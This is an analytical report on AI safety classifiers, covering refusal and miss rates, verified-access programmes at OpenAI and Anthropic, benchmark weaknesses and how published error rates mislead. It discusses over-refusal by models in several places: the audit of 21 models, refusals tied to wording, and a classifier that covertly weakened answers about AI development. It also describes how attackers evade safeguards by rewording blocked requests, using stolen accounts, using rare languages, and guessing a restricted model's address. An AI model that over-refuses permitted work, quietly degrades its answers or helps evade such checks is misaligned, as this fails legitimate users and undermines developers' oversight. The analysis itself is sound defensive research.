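| Setting | Model | Harmful requests handled badly | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.01% |
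| Model alone | Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0% |
| On Claude.ai | Fable 5 | 0.46% | 0.59% |
| On Claude.ai | Fable 5.1 | 0.47% | 0.34% |

On their own, both models refused almost no harmless requests, but the newer one handled harmful requests noticeably worse than the older one. Anthropic notes that it graded strictly, and that many of the failures were answers that discouraged drug use but included procedural detail. On Claude.ai, the newer model was a real improvement, because refusals of harmless requests fell by about two-fifths while the handling of harmful ones barely changed.

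These figures describe the model's trained behaviour and its instructions, so they don't measure how often the classifiers err. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra are good evidence that both kinds of error can fall together, but they also describe the model's own refusals rather than classifier errors.

### Where accuracy stops helping

Better classifiers help most with harmless requests that look dangerous, such as the question about natural selection in giraffes. They cannot help with dual-use requests that a researcher and an attacker would word identically.

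This may explain who benefited from the August update. Anthropic could exempt school biology and ordinary medicine because they differ visibly from weapons work, but it kept blocking dual-use professional research. As a developer fixes the easier mistakes, a larger share of the remaining ones will be this hard, so a second cut of 85% would probably be more difficult than the first.

More capable models also offset some of the gains, because they justify a lower threshold. Anthropic's release pause of November 2026 came after nearly two years of published improvements to its classifiers. Better classifiers can shrink the trade-off for a given model, but a developer that keeps releasing stronger models has to keep improving its classifiers to stop the trade-off from growing.

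Anthropic has relied on verification as well as accuracy. When it released Fable 5.2 that month, it also offered the same underlying model, as Mythos 5.2, to cybersecurity and biomedical research organisations that applied through its recently expanded verification programmes.

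## The case for deciding by who is asking

A fourth position is that the system should also use evidence about the person asking, because a defender and an attacker can send the same words. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that could come from someone who wants to repair a program or someone who plans to break into it.

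*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) makes a similar argument about AI tools that design proteins. Screening software can compare a new design with known pathogens, but it misses dangerous designs that resemble nothing known, and nobody can reliably predict from a sequence whether a new protein will be toxic. The paper proposes copying banks, which confirm a customer's identity and then watch for suspicious transactions. A university would vouch for its scientists, and the company hosting the tool would check whether their work matched its stated purpose. If a user generated sequences resembling influenza proteins, a reviewer would let a vaccine researcher continue after confirming the purpose, but would investigate further if the user had declared a project on mitochondrial genomes.

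### What verification does to the arithmetic

Bayes' theorem shows how much the identity of the sender can matter:

odds of harm after the score = odds of harm before the score × likelihood ratio

A score's likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a harmful request is to get that score than a legitimate one. Suppose a request gets a score with a likelihood ratio of 1,000, and the developer blocks any request with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful.

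| | Open to everyone | Verified users only |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Chance of harm after the score | about 1% | about 0.01% |
| Decision | Block | Allow |
| Likelihood ratio needed for a block | about 100 | about 10,000 |

The developer blocks the request in the open pool and allows it in the verified one, although the text and the score are the same.

The hundredfold difference in base rates is a demanding assumption. Suppose that everyone sends the same number of requests, that wrongdoers are as likely as legitimate users to apply for verification, and that the developer approves 90% of legitimate applicants. To get a hundredfold difference, it can approve only 0.9% of the wrongdoers who apply. If wrongdoers are ten times as likely to apply, because they want a less guarded model, it can approve only 0.09% of those applicants.

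### Verified access at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, classifiers sent suspicious traffic to the weaker GPT-5.2, and affected users could regain access to the stronger model by verifying their identity. In April, OpenAI added higher tiers with a model trained to refuse less, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026).

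OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the tiers with two requests. The first was to write a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. For an ordinary user, the system either blocked the request or declined to write the exploit and offered safer help. For a user with trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on. The second request was to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 declined even when the user had trusted access, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group of defenders, built the attack and tried it successfully on a test server.

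OpenAI now calls the scheme Daybreak and divides it into two levels, Blue and Red. An individual needs a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. OpenAI reduces refusals for Blue users on two of its GPT-6 models, but not on the stronger GPT-6 Astra, which requires Red.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
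|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

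An individual must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A security firm applying for Red Team Access must provide evidence of its work, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the top tier. Some activities, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, remain forbidden in every tier.

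Both companies are more restrictive in biology. Under OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an organisation applies on behalf of its researchers, whose purpose must fit the organisation's mission. It must also guard against misuse by its own staff and report any suspected unauthorised access within 24 hours. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved researchers a version of its Mythos models with safeguards meant for professional research. R&D World reported that in September 2026 the programme was open by invitation to selected American organisations. In *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic now invites life sciences researchers to apply. Approval for security work does not loosen the biology safeguards.

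### Evidence that counts against a user

Verification lowers the developer's estimate of how likely a user is to cause harm, and a suspicious history raises it. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk.

If an account has recently sent many risky-looking requests about biology or security, OpenAI may temporarily apply its extra checks to everything the account sends to some GPT-5.6 models, even on unrelated subjects. New flags extend the period, and reporting a mistaken block does not immediately end it.

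In the Bayesian example, suppose an account's history of flags raises its base rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. Even an average request from that account then reaches the 0.1% threshold. Raising the base rate is reasonable only if the flags are good evidence of bad intent, and a virologist's repeated flags are not good evidence. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said it planned to move from account-level to request-level checks in most cases, partly because verification would not suit everyone, but it kept account-level checks for GPT-5.6.

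### Answers between yes and no

When a developer is unsure about a user, it can also have a model give a partial answer. The fallback model is one way to do this. Another is the "safe completion", which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI trains the model to give the most helpful answer that stays within its safety rules, so the decision depends less on guessing the user's intent. In its safe completion for the React example, the model declined to write the exploit but offered a tool for finding vulnerable versions, along with rules for spotting attacks in a server's logs.

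A partial answer can be better than both a block and a full answer. Suppose that a missed harmful request does 999 times as much harm as a wrongful block, which gives the 0.1% threshold under the cost rule. Suppose also that a partial answer hurts a legitimate user 30% as much as a block, and does 5% as much harm as a full answer when the user is a wrongdoer. The developer should then answer fully when the chance of harm is below about 0.03%, block when it is above about 1.4%, and answer partially in between. The request in the earlier example, which had a 1% chance of harm in the open pool, would get a partial answer instead of a block.

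The 5% is the weak point because a patient attacker may be able to combine several partial answers. It is also hard to measure whether the answers are useful. The safe-completion tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mainly measure the share of responses that do not break the company's safety policies. A flat refusal would pass that test, so OpenAI has to measure over-refusal separately.

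Anthropic has tried a different kind of partial access, in which the user receives a finished product but cannot talk to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest repairs. A customer cannot ask the scanner to write an exploit. But a list of flaws is also useful to an attacker, so the arrangement is safest when the customer owns the code.

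### Stolen accounts and dishonest users

Wrongdoers have a strong reason to steal a verified account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some recent misuse of AI models involved stolen or misappropriated business credentials. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) describes how members of a Discord group reached Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations. They used a contractor's access and guessed the model's web address from the company's naming habits.

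Anthropic also says that companies copying its models often use thousands of fake accounts. This shows that ordinary accounts are easy to create, but not that anyone has got past an identity check.

A few stolen accounts could undo the benefit of verification. Suppose verified users send 10 million requests, one of which is harmful. If a thief takes over one account and sends 100 more harmful requests before anyone notices, the base rate rises to about 1 in 100,000, the same as in the open pool. An alarming request from a verified user then has about a 1% chance of being harmful, but the system still allows it.

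Both companies have therefore tightened their login rules. OpenAI requires individuals to use a physical key whose credentials can't be copied to another device. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant logins even in its lowest tier. Red Team applicants must also confirm that they run background checks and that staff use devices the organisation controls.

These rules make accounts harder to steal, but they can't show what an approved person intends. Someone can pass every check under their own name and then hide the purpose of their work, a possibility raised by a September 2026 report of concealed biology research. OpenAI says in *Enterprise Trusted Access for Cyber* that it does not expect its checks to prevent all misuse.

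Feldman and colleagues argue that a developer needs to both verify users' identities and monitor their activity. A developer that only verifies identities will miss a trusted user who gradually turns to misuse, while one that only monitors activity may not be able to trace it to a person.

### The cost in privacy

To monitor users over time, a developer has to keep a record of their requests. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has stored prompts to and answers from its Mythos-class models, including Fable, for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one gets through.

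Anthropic already stored conversations from its consumer plans, so the rule mainly affected businesses that had negotiated zero data retention, under which Anthropic keeps no record. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) warned clients that the new rule overrode those agreements and that they could not opt out. By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

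These protections did not solve the problem for many banks, law firms and drug companies, which must follow rules about who may see certain information. In September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that lets a business keep the records in its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software still analyses the records for signs of misuse, but it sends any warning to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. The customer also has to find people to read the warnings, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out.

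This should work well against a thief who has stolen an employee's password, because the employer wants to catch the thief too. It is weaker if the wrongdoer runs the organisation or reviews its warnings.

The system was not yet generally available when Anthropic updated its verification rules in October. In the meantime, the company allowed eligible customers to use Fable with zero data retention, and extended the exemption to their verified security work. For those customers, Anthropic gave up the stored records it had called necessary for detecting the most sophisticated misuse.

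OpenAI faces the same conflict. Its *Trusted Access for Cyber* treats zero data retention as separate from approval. In April the company warned that it might limit its more permissive models where it could not see how customers used them.

### Who is left out

Independent researchers can get less access than companies. Anthropic lets an individual apply only for Defense Access, so a penetration tester who works alone cannot get its help with writing exploits. A small firm without a recognised accreditation can apply for Red Team Access if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and meets other conditions. An independent researcher cannot apply to OpenAI's biology scheme without an organisation.

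Feldman and colleagues suggest that institutions sponsor outside researchers and take responsibility for them. They see little reason for unaffiliated people to use tools that could design a pandemic pathogen, unless those people do cutting-edge research. This rule is reasonable for a specialised protein-design tool, but they note that general-purpose chatbots have many more legitimate users.

Researchers outside the United States have also had less access. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic initially limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations and said it was working with the US government to admit others. When Anthropic decides whom to approve for security work, it considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the organisation to share its access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence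 or police customers. A legitimate defender could therefore lose access because of where it is based or who its customers are.

Students may have to rely on their universities. OpenAI rejects individual applicants under 18, and Anthropic's security programme excludes users on its free plan. A university can apply to Anthropic as an organisation, but if it has not, its students have to pay for a plan and apply individually.

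Verification can also make unverified users look more suspicious. Suppose 50 harmful requests and 5,000 legitimate ones get the same high risk score, so about 1% of them are harmful. If the people who sent 4,000 of the legitimate requests become verified and are handled separately, 1,050 requests remain, and nearly 5% of those are harmful. An independent researcher who cannot get verified now looks almost five times as suspicious, despite doing nothing differently.

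Some legitimate applicants fail verification for technical reasons. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC* (Alenezi), a certified bug-bounty hunter reported that OpenAI's identity check kept failing and restarting. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, another user, who had had trusted access since April, wrote that their work account could not meet the new login rules and that OpenAI had rejected the personal account they opened instead. OpenAI also removed some verified users' access because of an error in its process, and told them to apply again with no guarantee of approval. Its support staff cannot overturn a verification decision.

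Other applicants get through quickly. Anthropic's system blocked one researcher in the morning, and the company approved the researcher within three hours, according to the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026). The author got the impression that approval depended on public work tied to a specific organisation, such as published research or credit for finding flaws. If so, people early in their careers would find it harder to qualify.

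Neither company appears to have published how many people have applied to its verified schemes or what share it approved. In April, OpenAI announced plans to expand its security scheme to "thousands of verified individual defenders and hundreds of teams", but this is not a count of members. Even for Project Glasswing, Anthropic's earlier and more selective programme, Forrester put the number of partners in June at 150, while eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* put it at roughly 200.

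An identity check is a kind of classifier, with its own false positives and misses. Without figures on rejected applicants, nobody outside the companies can tell how many legitimate users verification helps and how many it turns away.

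## Whether published error rates measure what matters

All four positions rely on error rates. A supporter of strict classifiers needs to know how much harm gets past them, and a critic of overblocking needs to know how many legitimate users they stop. The engineering position depends on both figures, measured under the same rules. Someone who favours verification would want both figures separately for verified and unverified users. Most of the error rates that developers publish measure something slightly different.

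### Requests, sessions and users

Around the time of Fable 5's launch, several groups measured how often its classifiers intervened. Anthropic reported the first figure in this table, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* collected the others.

| What the group counted | Share refused or sent to a weaker model |
|---|---|
| Sessions, in Anthropic's early data | under 5% |
| Tasks in Artificial Analysis's index | about 8% |
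| Questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge | 9% |
| Long computer tasks in Agents' Last Exam | about 35% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | nearly 100% |

All of these figures can be right, because each group sent the model a different mix of requests. Even two tests of the same subject can disagree. The 120-question test in June found no blocks in computer security, presumably because its academic multiple-choice questions looked less like real hacking than Vals AI's did.

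Anthropic published its figure on launch day, so the figure must be based on use before the model's general release, and those early users may have used the model differently from the public. The figure went out of date within weeks, when Anthropic brought the model back after its suspension and added a classifier that flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

A rate per session can't be compared with a rate per request. If each request has an independent chance *q* of being flagged, the share of sessions with at least one flag is

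1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

where *n* is the number of requests in a session. Suppose that a classifier flags 0.05% of requests, that each session has 20 requests and that each user has 50 sessions a month. The flags could fall evenly on everyone, or they could all fall on a few users who have every request blocked.

| Share with at least one flag | Flags spread evenly | Flags concentrated on a few users |
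|---|---|---|
| Requests | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Sessions | 1% | 0.05% |
| Users, over a month | 39% | 0.05% |

Real traffic lies somewhere between the two columns. A virologist gets flagged repeatedly, while a programmer might get flagged once by chance. The rate per request is the same in both columns, so a developer can't tell from it whether the classifier is annoying two users in five or shutting out one in 2,000.

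The choice of unit also affects the comparison between Anthropic's two best-known figures. Sharma and colleagues found 0.38% extra refusals in a sample of conversations, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' system flagged 0.05% of queries. If a typical conversation contained five queries and the flags were independent, a rate of 0.05% per query would be about 0.25% per conversation, and much of the apparent improvement would disappear.

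The first sample also came only from Claude.ai's free and Pro plans. It left out companies that use the model through its API, which is probably how many professional chemists use it.

A count of flagged sessions doesn't measure how early in each session the flag came. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged conversation stays with the weaker model, so a flag on the second of a user's 40 messages can move 39 answers to that model. That session counts the same as one in which only the last message was flagged.

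### Percentage cuts and their starting points

Anthropic reported an 85% cut in biology fallbacks but not the rate before or after, so readers can't tell how common fallbacks still are. The rate could have fallen from 90% of biology requests to 13.5%, or from 1% to 0.15%. Anthropic also changed what the 85% referred to, from all biology-related fallbacks in August to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine in September.

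The size of a cut in the refusal rate also depends on the starting rate. Cunningham and colleagues' final system refused 0.05% of real traffic, and there are four possible baselines for that figure in their papers and Sharma's.

| Earlier system | Its refusal rate | Change to 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 classifiers, rules on several kinds of weapon | 1.74% | 97% lower |
| 2025 classifiers, chemical weapons only | 0.38% | 87% lower |
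| The 2026 team's own version of the 2025 design | 0.073% | 32% lower |
| Two-stage cascade without probes | 0.036% | 39% higher |

The team's own version of the older design already refused only 0.073% of traffic, so most of the fall from 1.74% came before the new designs. Better training data or a higher threshold could explain this, but the published figures don't separate the two. The evidence that the new designs resist attacks better and cost less to run is much stronger than the evidence that they refuse less traffic.

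### Missed requests that nobody counts

A developer can count the requests its classifier blocks, but harmful requests that the classifier misses look like ordinary traffic in the logs. To find them, someone has to check the traffic again with a different method, which will also miss some. For example, Anthropic's self-assessment check caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful. That figure excludes any harmful conversations the stronger classifier missed.

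A developer could estimate how many harmful requests go undetected by using a method ecologists use to count fish. They catch some, mark them, release them and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The developer would compare two detectors instead. Suppose the first finds 80 harmful requests, the second finds 60, and 48 are on both lists. The second detector found 60% of what the first one found, so a reasonable guess is that it found 60% of all harmful requests. That makes 100 in total, of which both detectors missed 8. But the estimate assumes that the two detectors fail independently. A disguise that gets past one will often get past the other, which makes the overlap larger than it would be if they were independent, and the estimated total too low.

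Developers mostly estimate misses from test attacks instead, and the result depends heavily on which attacks they use. Sharma and colleagues' computer-generated jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against a model without classifiers and 4.4% of the time against one with them. The researchers also replayed a sample of the prompts that paid testers had sent to their earlier system. Those succeeded about 14% of the time without classifiers and 0.5% with them. The 14% rate was probably so low because the testers had watered down their questions to get past the safeguards. With classifiers, the success rate was about nine times higher in the first test than in the second, but in both tests the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The share of attacks stopped therefore seems to be a steadier measure than the success rate.

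When a test finds no successful attacks, the rule of three gives the highest success rate that the test cannot rule out. If each attack has a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that all *n* attacks fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

A test in which every attack fails is weak evidence that an attacker who tries as many times will also fail. If 1,000 test attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

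Fable 5.1 gave no useful information in response to Gray Swan's 100 harmful questions, but the true rate at which it does so could still be up to about 3%. The rule also works for hours of effort if discoveries come at a steady rate. Anthropic's bounty programme before the launch of Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. The true rate could still be as high as three per 1,000 hours, or one every 333 hours, and ten people working full time would put in 333 hours in less than a week. Testing hours are also often estimates. Sharma and colleagues reported more than 3,000 hours of testing, but their central estimate from usage logs was 4,720, with a 90% range of 3,242 to 7,417.

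The rule assumes that the attacks are independent, which they rarely are. One of Anthropic's outside partners sent Fable 5 harmful requests about cyberattacks, both plainly worded and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them. Suppose the partner had used each technique on 100 requests. With 3,000 failures, the rule would put the success rate below 0.1%. But if a technique fails on one request, it will probably fail on the next one too. The sample for estimating whether a *new* technique would work is therefore 30, not 3,000, and the upper limit on its chance of success is about 10%.

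Even that limit applies only to techniques like the ones tested. These were public, so the developer could have trained its classifiers against them. A serious attacker would presumably look for an unpublished technique.

### Prompts that only sound dangerous

Benchmarks avoid the problem of sorting real traffic because researchers decide in advance which prompts are harmless. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts of ten types, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Many of the safe prompts use a violent word in a harmless sense, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", where "kill" means to stop a computer program. Several leading models of the time refused a substantial share of the safe prompts. The researchers blamed "lexical overfitting", meaning that the models were too sensitive to particular words and phrases. Adding safety instructions to a model's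 system prompt changed its behaviour, but too inconsistently to fix the problem.

Developers can soon memorize a set of 250 prompts. In 2024 Cui, Chiang and colleagues published OR-Bench, which used language models to write the prompts automatically. One model wrote harmful prompts and reworded them as harmless ones that still sounded harmful, and other models filtered out any that were unsafe. This produced about 80,000 harmless prompts in ten categories. About 1,000 of them formed a harder set that even strong models often refused. OR-Bench also included about 600 harmful prompts to identify models that answered everything.

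Both benchmarks test whether a model overreacts to wording, which is only a proxy for whether it turns away real users. Most of the people Fable 5 blocked were asking about a subject that the classifier covered. A vaccine researcher's question sounds dangerous because it really is about growing a virus, and the answer could help an attacker. A classifier could allow every safe prompt in XSTest and still block every question about virology. It could also look worse than it is by doing badly on thousands of odd OR-Bench prompts that no real person would send.

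Because of Goodhart's law, OR-Bench is also less informative about a system that its developer tuned on it. Sharma and colleagues set their thresholds partly to keep refusals on OR-Bench under a limit, so a low refusal rate on it is weak evidence that their system rarely refuses other harmless questions.

### An audit of 21 models

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, May 2026) measured both kinds of error together in 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The audit used the prompts from XSTest, OR-Bench and two benchmarks about social groups. Two of the models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B, also judged the responses, sorting more than 7.1 million into refusals, safe answers and unsafe answers. The refusals came from the models' own training, with no separate classifier. The table gives four of the OR-Bench results.

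| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Al Hasan and Biswas report that over-refusal ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%, although their full table includes a model at 0.04%. Across the 21 models, the correlation between over-refusal and harmful answers was close to zero (−0.032). They conclude that the two failures are independent, with no predictable trade-off between them.

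This finding is consistent with the trade-off that every threshold involves. That trade-off appears when a developer moves the threshold of one classifier, whereas the audit compared different models, each at a single setting. Some models are better than others at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

The bell-curve example shows how this can hide a trade-off. The weaker classifier misses 8.8% of harmful requests at a false-positive rate of 5%, and the stronger one misses 9.2% at a rate of 0.38%. Cutting the weaker classifier's false-positive rate to 0.38% would raise its miss rate to 37%. Someone who saw only the first two results would wrongly think that a false-positive rate 13 times as high barely reduces the share of harmful requests missed.

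The correlation also depends heavily on one model, Airavata, which refuses far more harmless prompts than any other model and still answers many harmful ones. Without it, the correlation calculated from the full table is about −0.40, so among the other 20 models, those that refused more harmless prompts tended to give fewer harmful answers. With so few models, even −0.40 could be chance. The audit does support a narrower claim that matters for the engineering position, which is that a high refusal rate doesn't prove a model is safe and that a model such as Qwen-2.5-7B can do well on both measures.

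A model's over-refusal rate also depends on the benchmark. Airavata refused 40.70% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench and 50.04% of those in ToxiGen, a collection of statements about social groups, but only 0.62% in BOLD, which uses text from Wikipedia. A benchmark's average can hide differences between social groups. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of harmless ToxiGen prompts overall but 16.32% of those that mentioned Jewish people. Its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

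A published error rate may also use the wrong denominator. Al Hasan and Biswas write that Llama-3-8B refused 4.22% of the safe prompts in XSTest. The test has 250 safe prompts, and no whole number out of 250 comes to 4.22%. But 19 out of 450 does, and 450 is the size of the whole test, including the unsafe prompts. Every other XSTest rate in their full table is also a multiple of 1/450. If they divided by the wrong total, the model refused 19 of the 250 safe prompts, or 7.6%.

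The audit gives some reason to trust figures on refusals more than figures on missed harm. The correlation between the results from the two models that judged the responses was 0.99 for over-refusal but only 0.36 for harmful answers. One judge put Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful answers at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. The judges differed mainly on answers that mixed warnings with partial help. A refusal is usually easy to recognise, but judging whether an answer is harmful requires deciding how much help is too much.

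### What a classifier learns from its examples

An error rate can also mislead because the classifier has learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right label in the training data but isn't the reason for it. A test set built the same way will contain the same pattern, so the shortcut lowers the measured error rate.

*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found such a pattern in two widely used sets of training data, where one kind of wording appeared almost only in answers labelled harmless. Several of the nine guard models tested relied partly on that wording, even when the rest of the answer was harmful. Two guards trained on more varied examples were much less affected. In the guards that relied on the wording, suppressing a small number of internal components greatly weakened that reliance, with little effect on ordinary accuracy. A developer that looked only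 at ordinary accuracy would therefore hardly have noticed either the flaw or the repair.

Shortcuts cause false positives as well. Training data for refusals often opens with a stock apology and then gives reasons. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained models on the same examples with and without the apology. Llama-3.1-8B properly answered 39% of the safe XSTest prompts when trained with the apology and 71% when trained without it. Removing the apology also raised the share of harmful prompts that the model answered from 2% to 6% on one of two test sets, while the share on the other stayed at 2%.

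Most published rates come from tests in English, or from traffic whose mix of languages the developer does not report. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in languages that are common on the web and 43.9% in languages that are rare there. These figures again measure the models' own refusals, but the researchers also built a harmfulness score from the models' internal activity, as a probe does. The score still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the rarer languages, although its values had shifted downwards. A threshold that works well in English would therefore be too high in those languages and miss more harm. In many cases, a few labelled examples in the new language were enough to correct the threshold.

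A miss rate averaged over all traffic would barely reflect this problem, because few people write in those languages. But a determined attacker can choose any language, so the miss rate in the worst language matters more than the average for stopping such attackers.

### What would settle the question

Experts could resolve much of this by reviewing random samples of real traffic that include both blocked and allowed requests. The reviewers shouldn't know which requests were blocked, because someone who knows that a classifier flagged a request is likely to read it more suspiciously.

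Measuring false positives this way would take fairly little work. In the earlier example of 10 million requests, the classifier with a 0.38% false-positive rate flagged about 38,000, nearly all of them harmless. A sample of 1,000 of these would be enough to show which subjects the mistakes came from and roughly how often each kind occurred. If the sample also recorded which requests came from the same session and the same user, the developer could publish the false-positive rates per request, per session and per user together.

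Misses are much harder to find. Only 5 harmful requests were left among almost 10 million allowed ones, so a random sample of 10,000 would have about a 0.5% chance of containing even one. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the experts would have to read about 4.5 million requests.

The experts could do better by concentrating on allowed requests that scored just below the threshold, then correcting for having sampled those more heavily. If 4 of the 5 missed requests were in the top 0.1% of scores, the experts would find them by reading about 10,000 requests. They would almost certainly not find the fifth if it were well disguised and had a very low score. To estimate how many requests like that get through, outside specialists could send disguised harmful requests from ordinary accounts without telling the experts. Because the number sent is known, the share missed can be calculated,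 although only for the disguises that the specialists think of.

Anthropic already keeps much of the data such a review would need. It stores most Fable traffic for 30 days and said at launch that it would use the records partly to identify false positives. But a sample from those records would leave out customers with zero data retention. Drug companies are among the businesses that want such terms, and classifiers are especially likely to block their chemists.

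Experts would still disagree about dual-use requests, because the text doesn't show whether a vaccine researcher or an attacker wrote them. Instead of guessing, experts could mark such requests as impossible to judge. How many they marked would help decide between two of the positions. If most blocked requests from legitimate users turned out to be plainly harmless, better classifiers could let them through. More training would help little if most were impossible to judge, and developers would have to learn more about who was asking.

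## What pressure from attackers and governments does to the errors

Even a careful review of real traffic shows only how a classifier performed in the month reviewed. Afterwards, attackers change how they write, governments react to reports of failure, and the developer adjusts the classifier in response. Two episodes at Anthropic in June 2026 show how this pressure can add false positives, whether or not it prevents harm.

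### Safeguards that users could not see

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, its new classifiers also covered requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips. In its system card, the safety document published with the model, Anthropic wrote that it was concerned about speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, but was uncertain how severe this risk was.

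Anthropic's other new classifiers openly switched a flagged user to a weaker model, but the one for AI development had Fable 5 itself give a deliberately weakened answer without notifying the user. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's original passage, which lists methods such as modifying the prompt and adjusting the model's internal activity. The company estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

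The effect on those few organisations could have been large. If they sent only as much traffic as the average organisation, Anthropic would have been weakening about 30% of their answers or more. They probably used the model more than most, which would lower that percentage. The 0.03% includes correct interventions as well as mistaken ones, as does Anthropic's launch figure for sessions.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the covert loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the "secret sabotage" policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic still let itself use its best model for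 frontier AI research.

According to Futurism, the research firm SemiAnalysis complained that Anthropic's filters were already affecting its work on running models on graphics chips. Outsiders could not tell whether this was a false positive, or even which classifier had caused it.

Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the launch, so that flagged requests about AI development would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces the company's explanation. Anthropic had reasoned that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making it robust takes time. The company thought it could target a hidden one more narrowly and release it quickly "with very few false positives". It now called choosing the hidden safeguard "the wrong tradeoff".

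A spokesperson warned Fortune that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers. The revised passage in the system card gives no new estimate of the traffic affected. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to stop restricting AI-development requests altogether. Howard's objection implied the same preference.

### How visible blocks help attackers

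Anthropic's reasoning about false positives was sound but incomplete. An attacker whose request is blocked can reword it and try again until the model answers. A classifier's miss rate for a single request therefore understates how often a persistent attacker succeeds.

The stronger classifier in the bell-curve example misses 4.7% of harmful requests at a false-positive rate of 1%. The table gives the chance that at least one of several rewordings of a harmful request gets through, and the false-positive rate the developer would have to accept to bring that chance back to 4.7%. Both figures assume that the rewordings succeed or fail independently.

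| Attempts by one attacker | Chance that at least one gets through | False-positive rate needed to keep the chance at 4.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 1% |
| 5 | 21% | 4.9% |
| 20 | 62% | 12% |
| 100 | 99% | 24% |

Real rewordings are not independent, because a classifier that recognises one version will often recognise the next, so repeated attempts help an attacker less than they would if each were independent. They still help, and to withstand an attacker who learns from each block, a developer using the same classifier has to lower the threshold and block more legitimate users.

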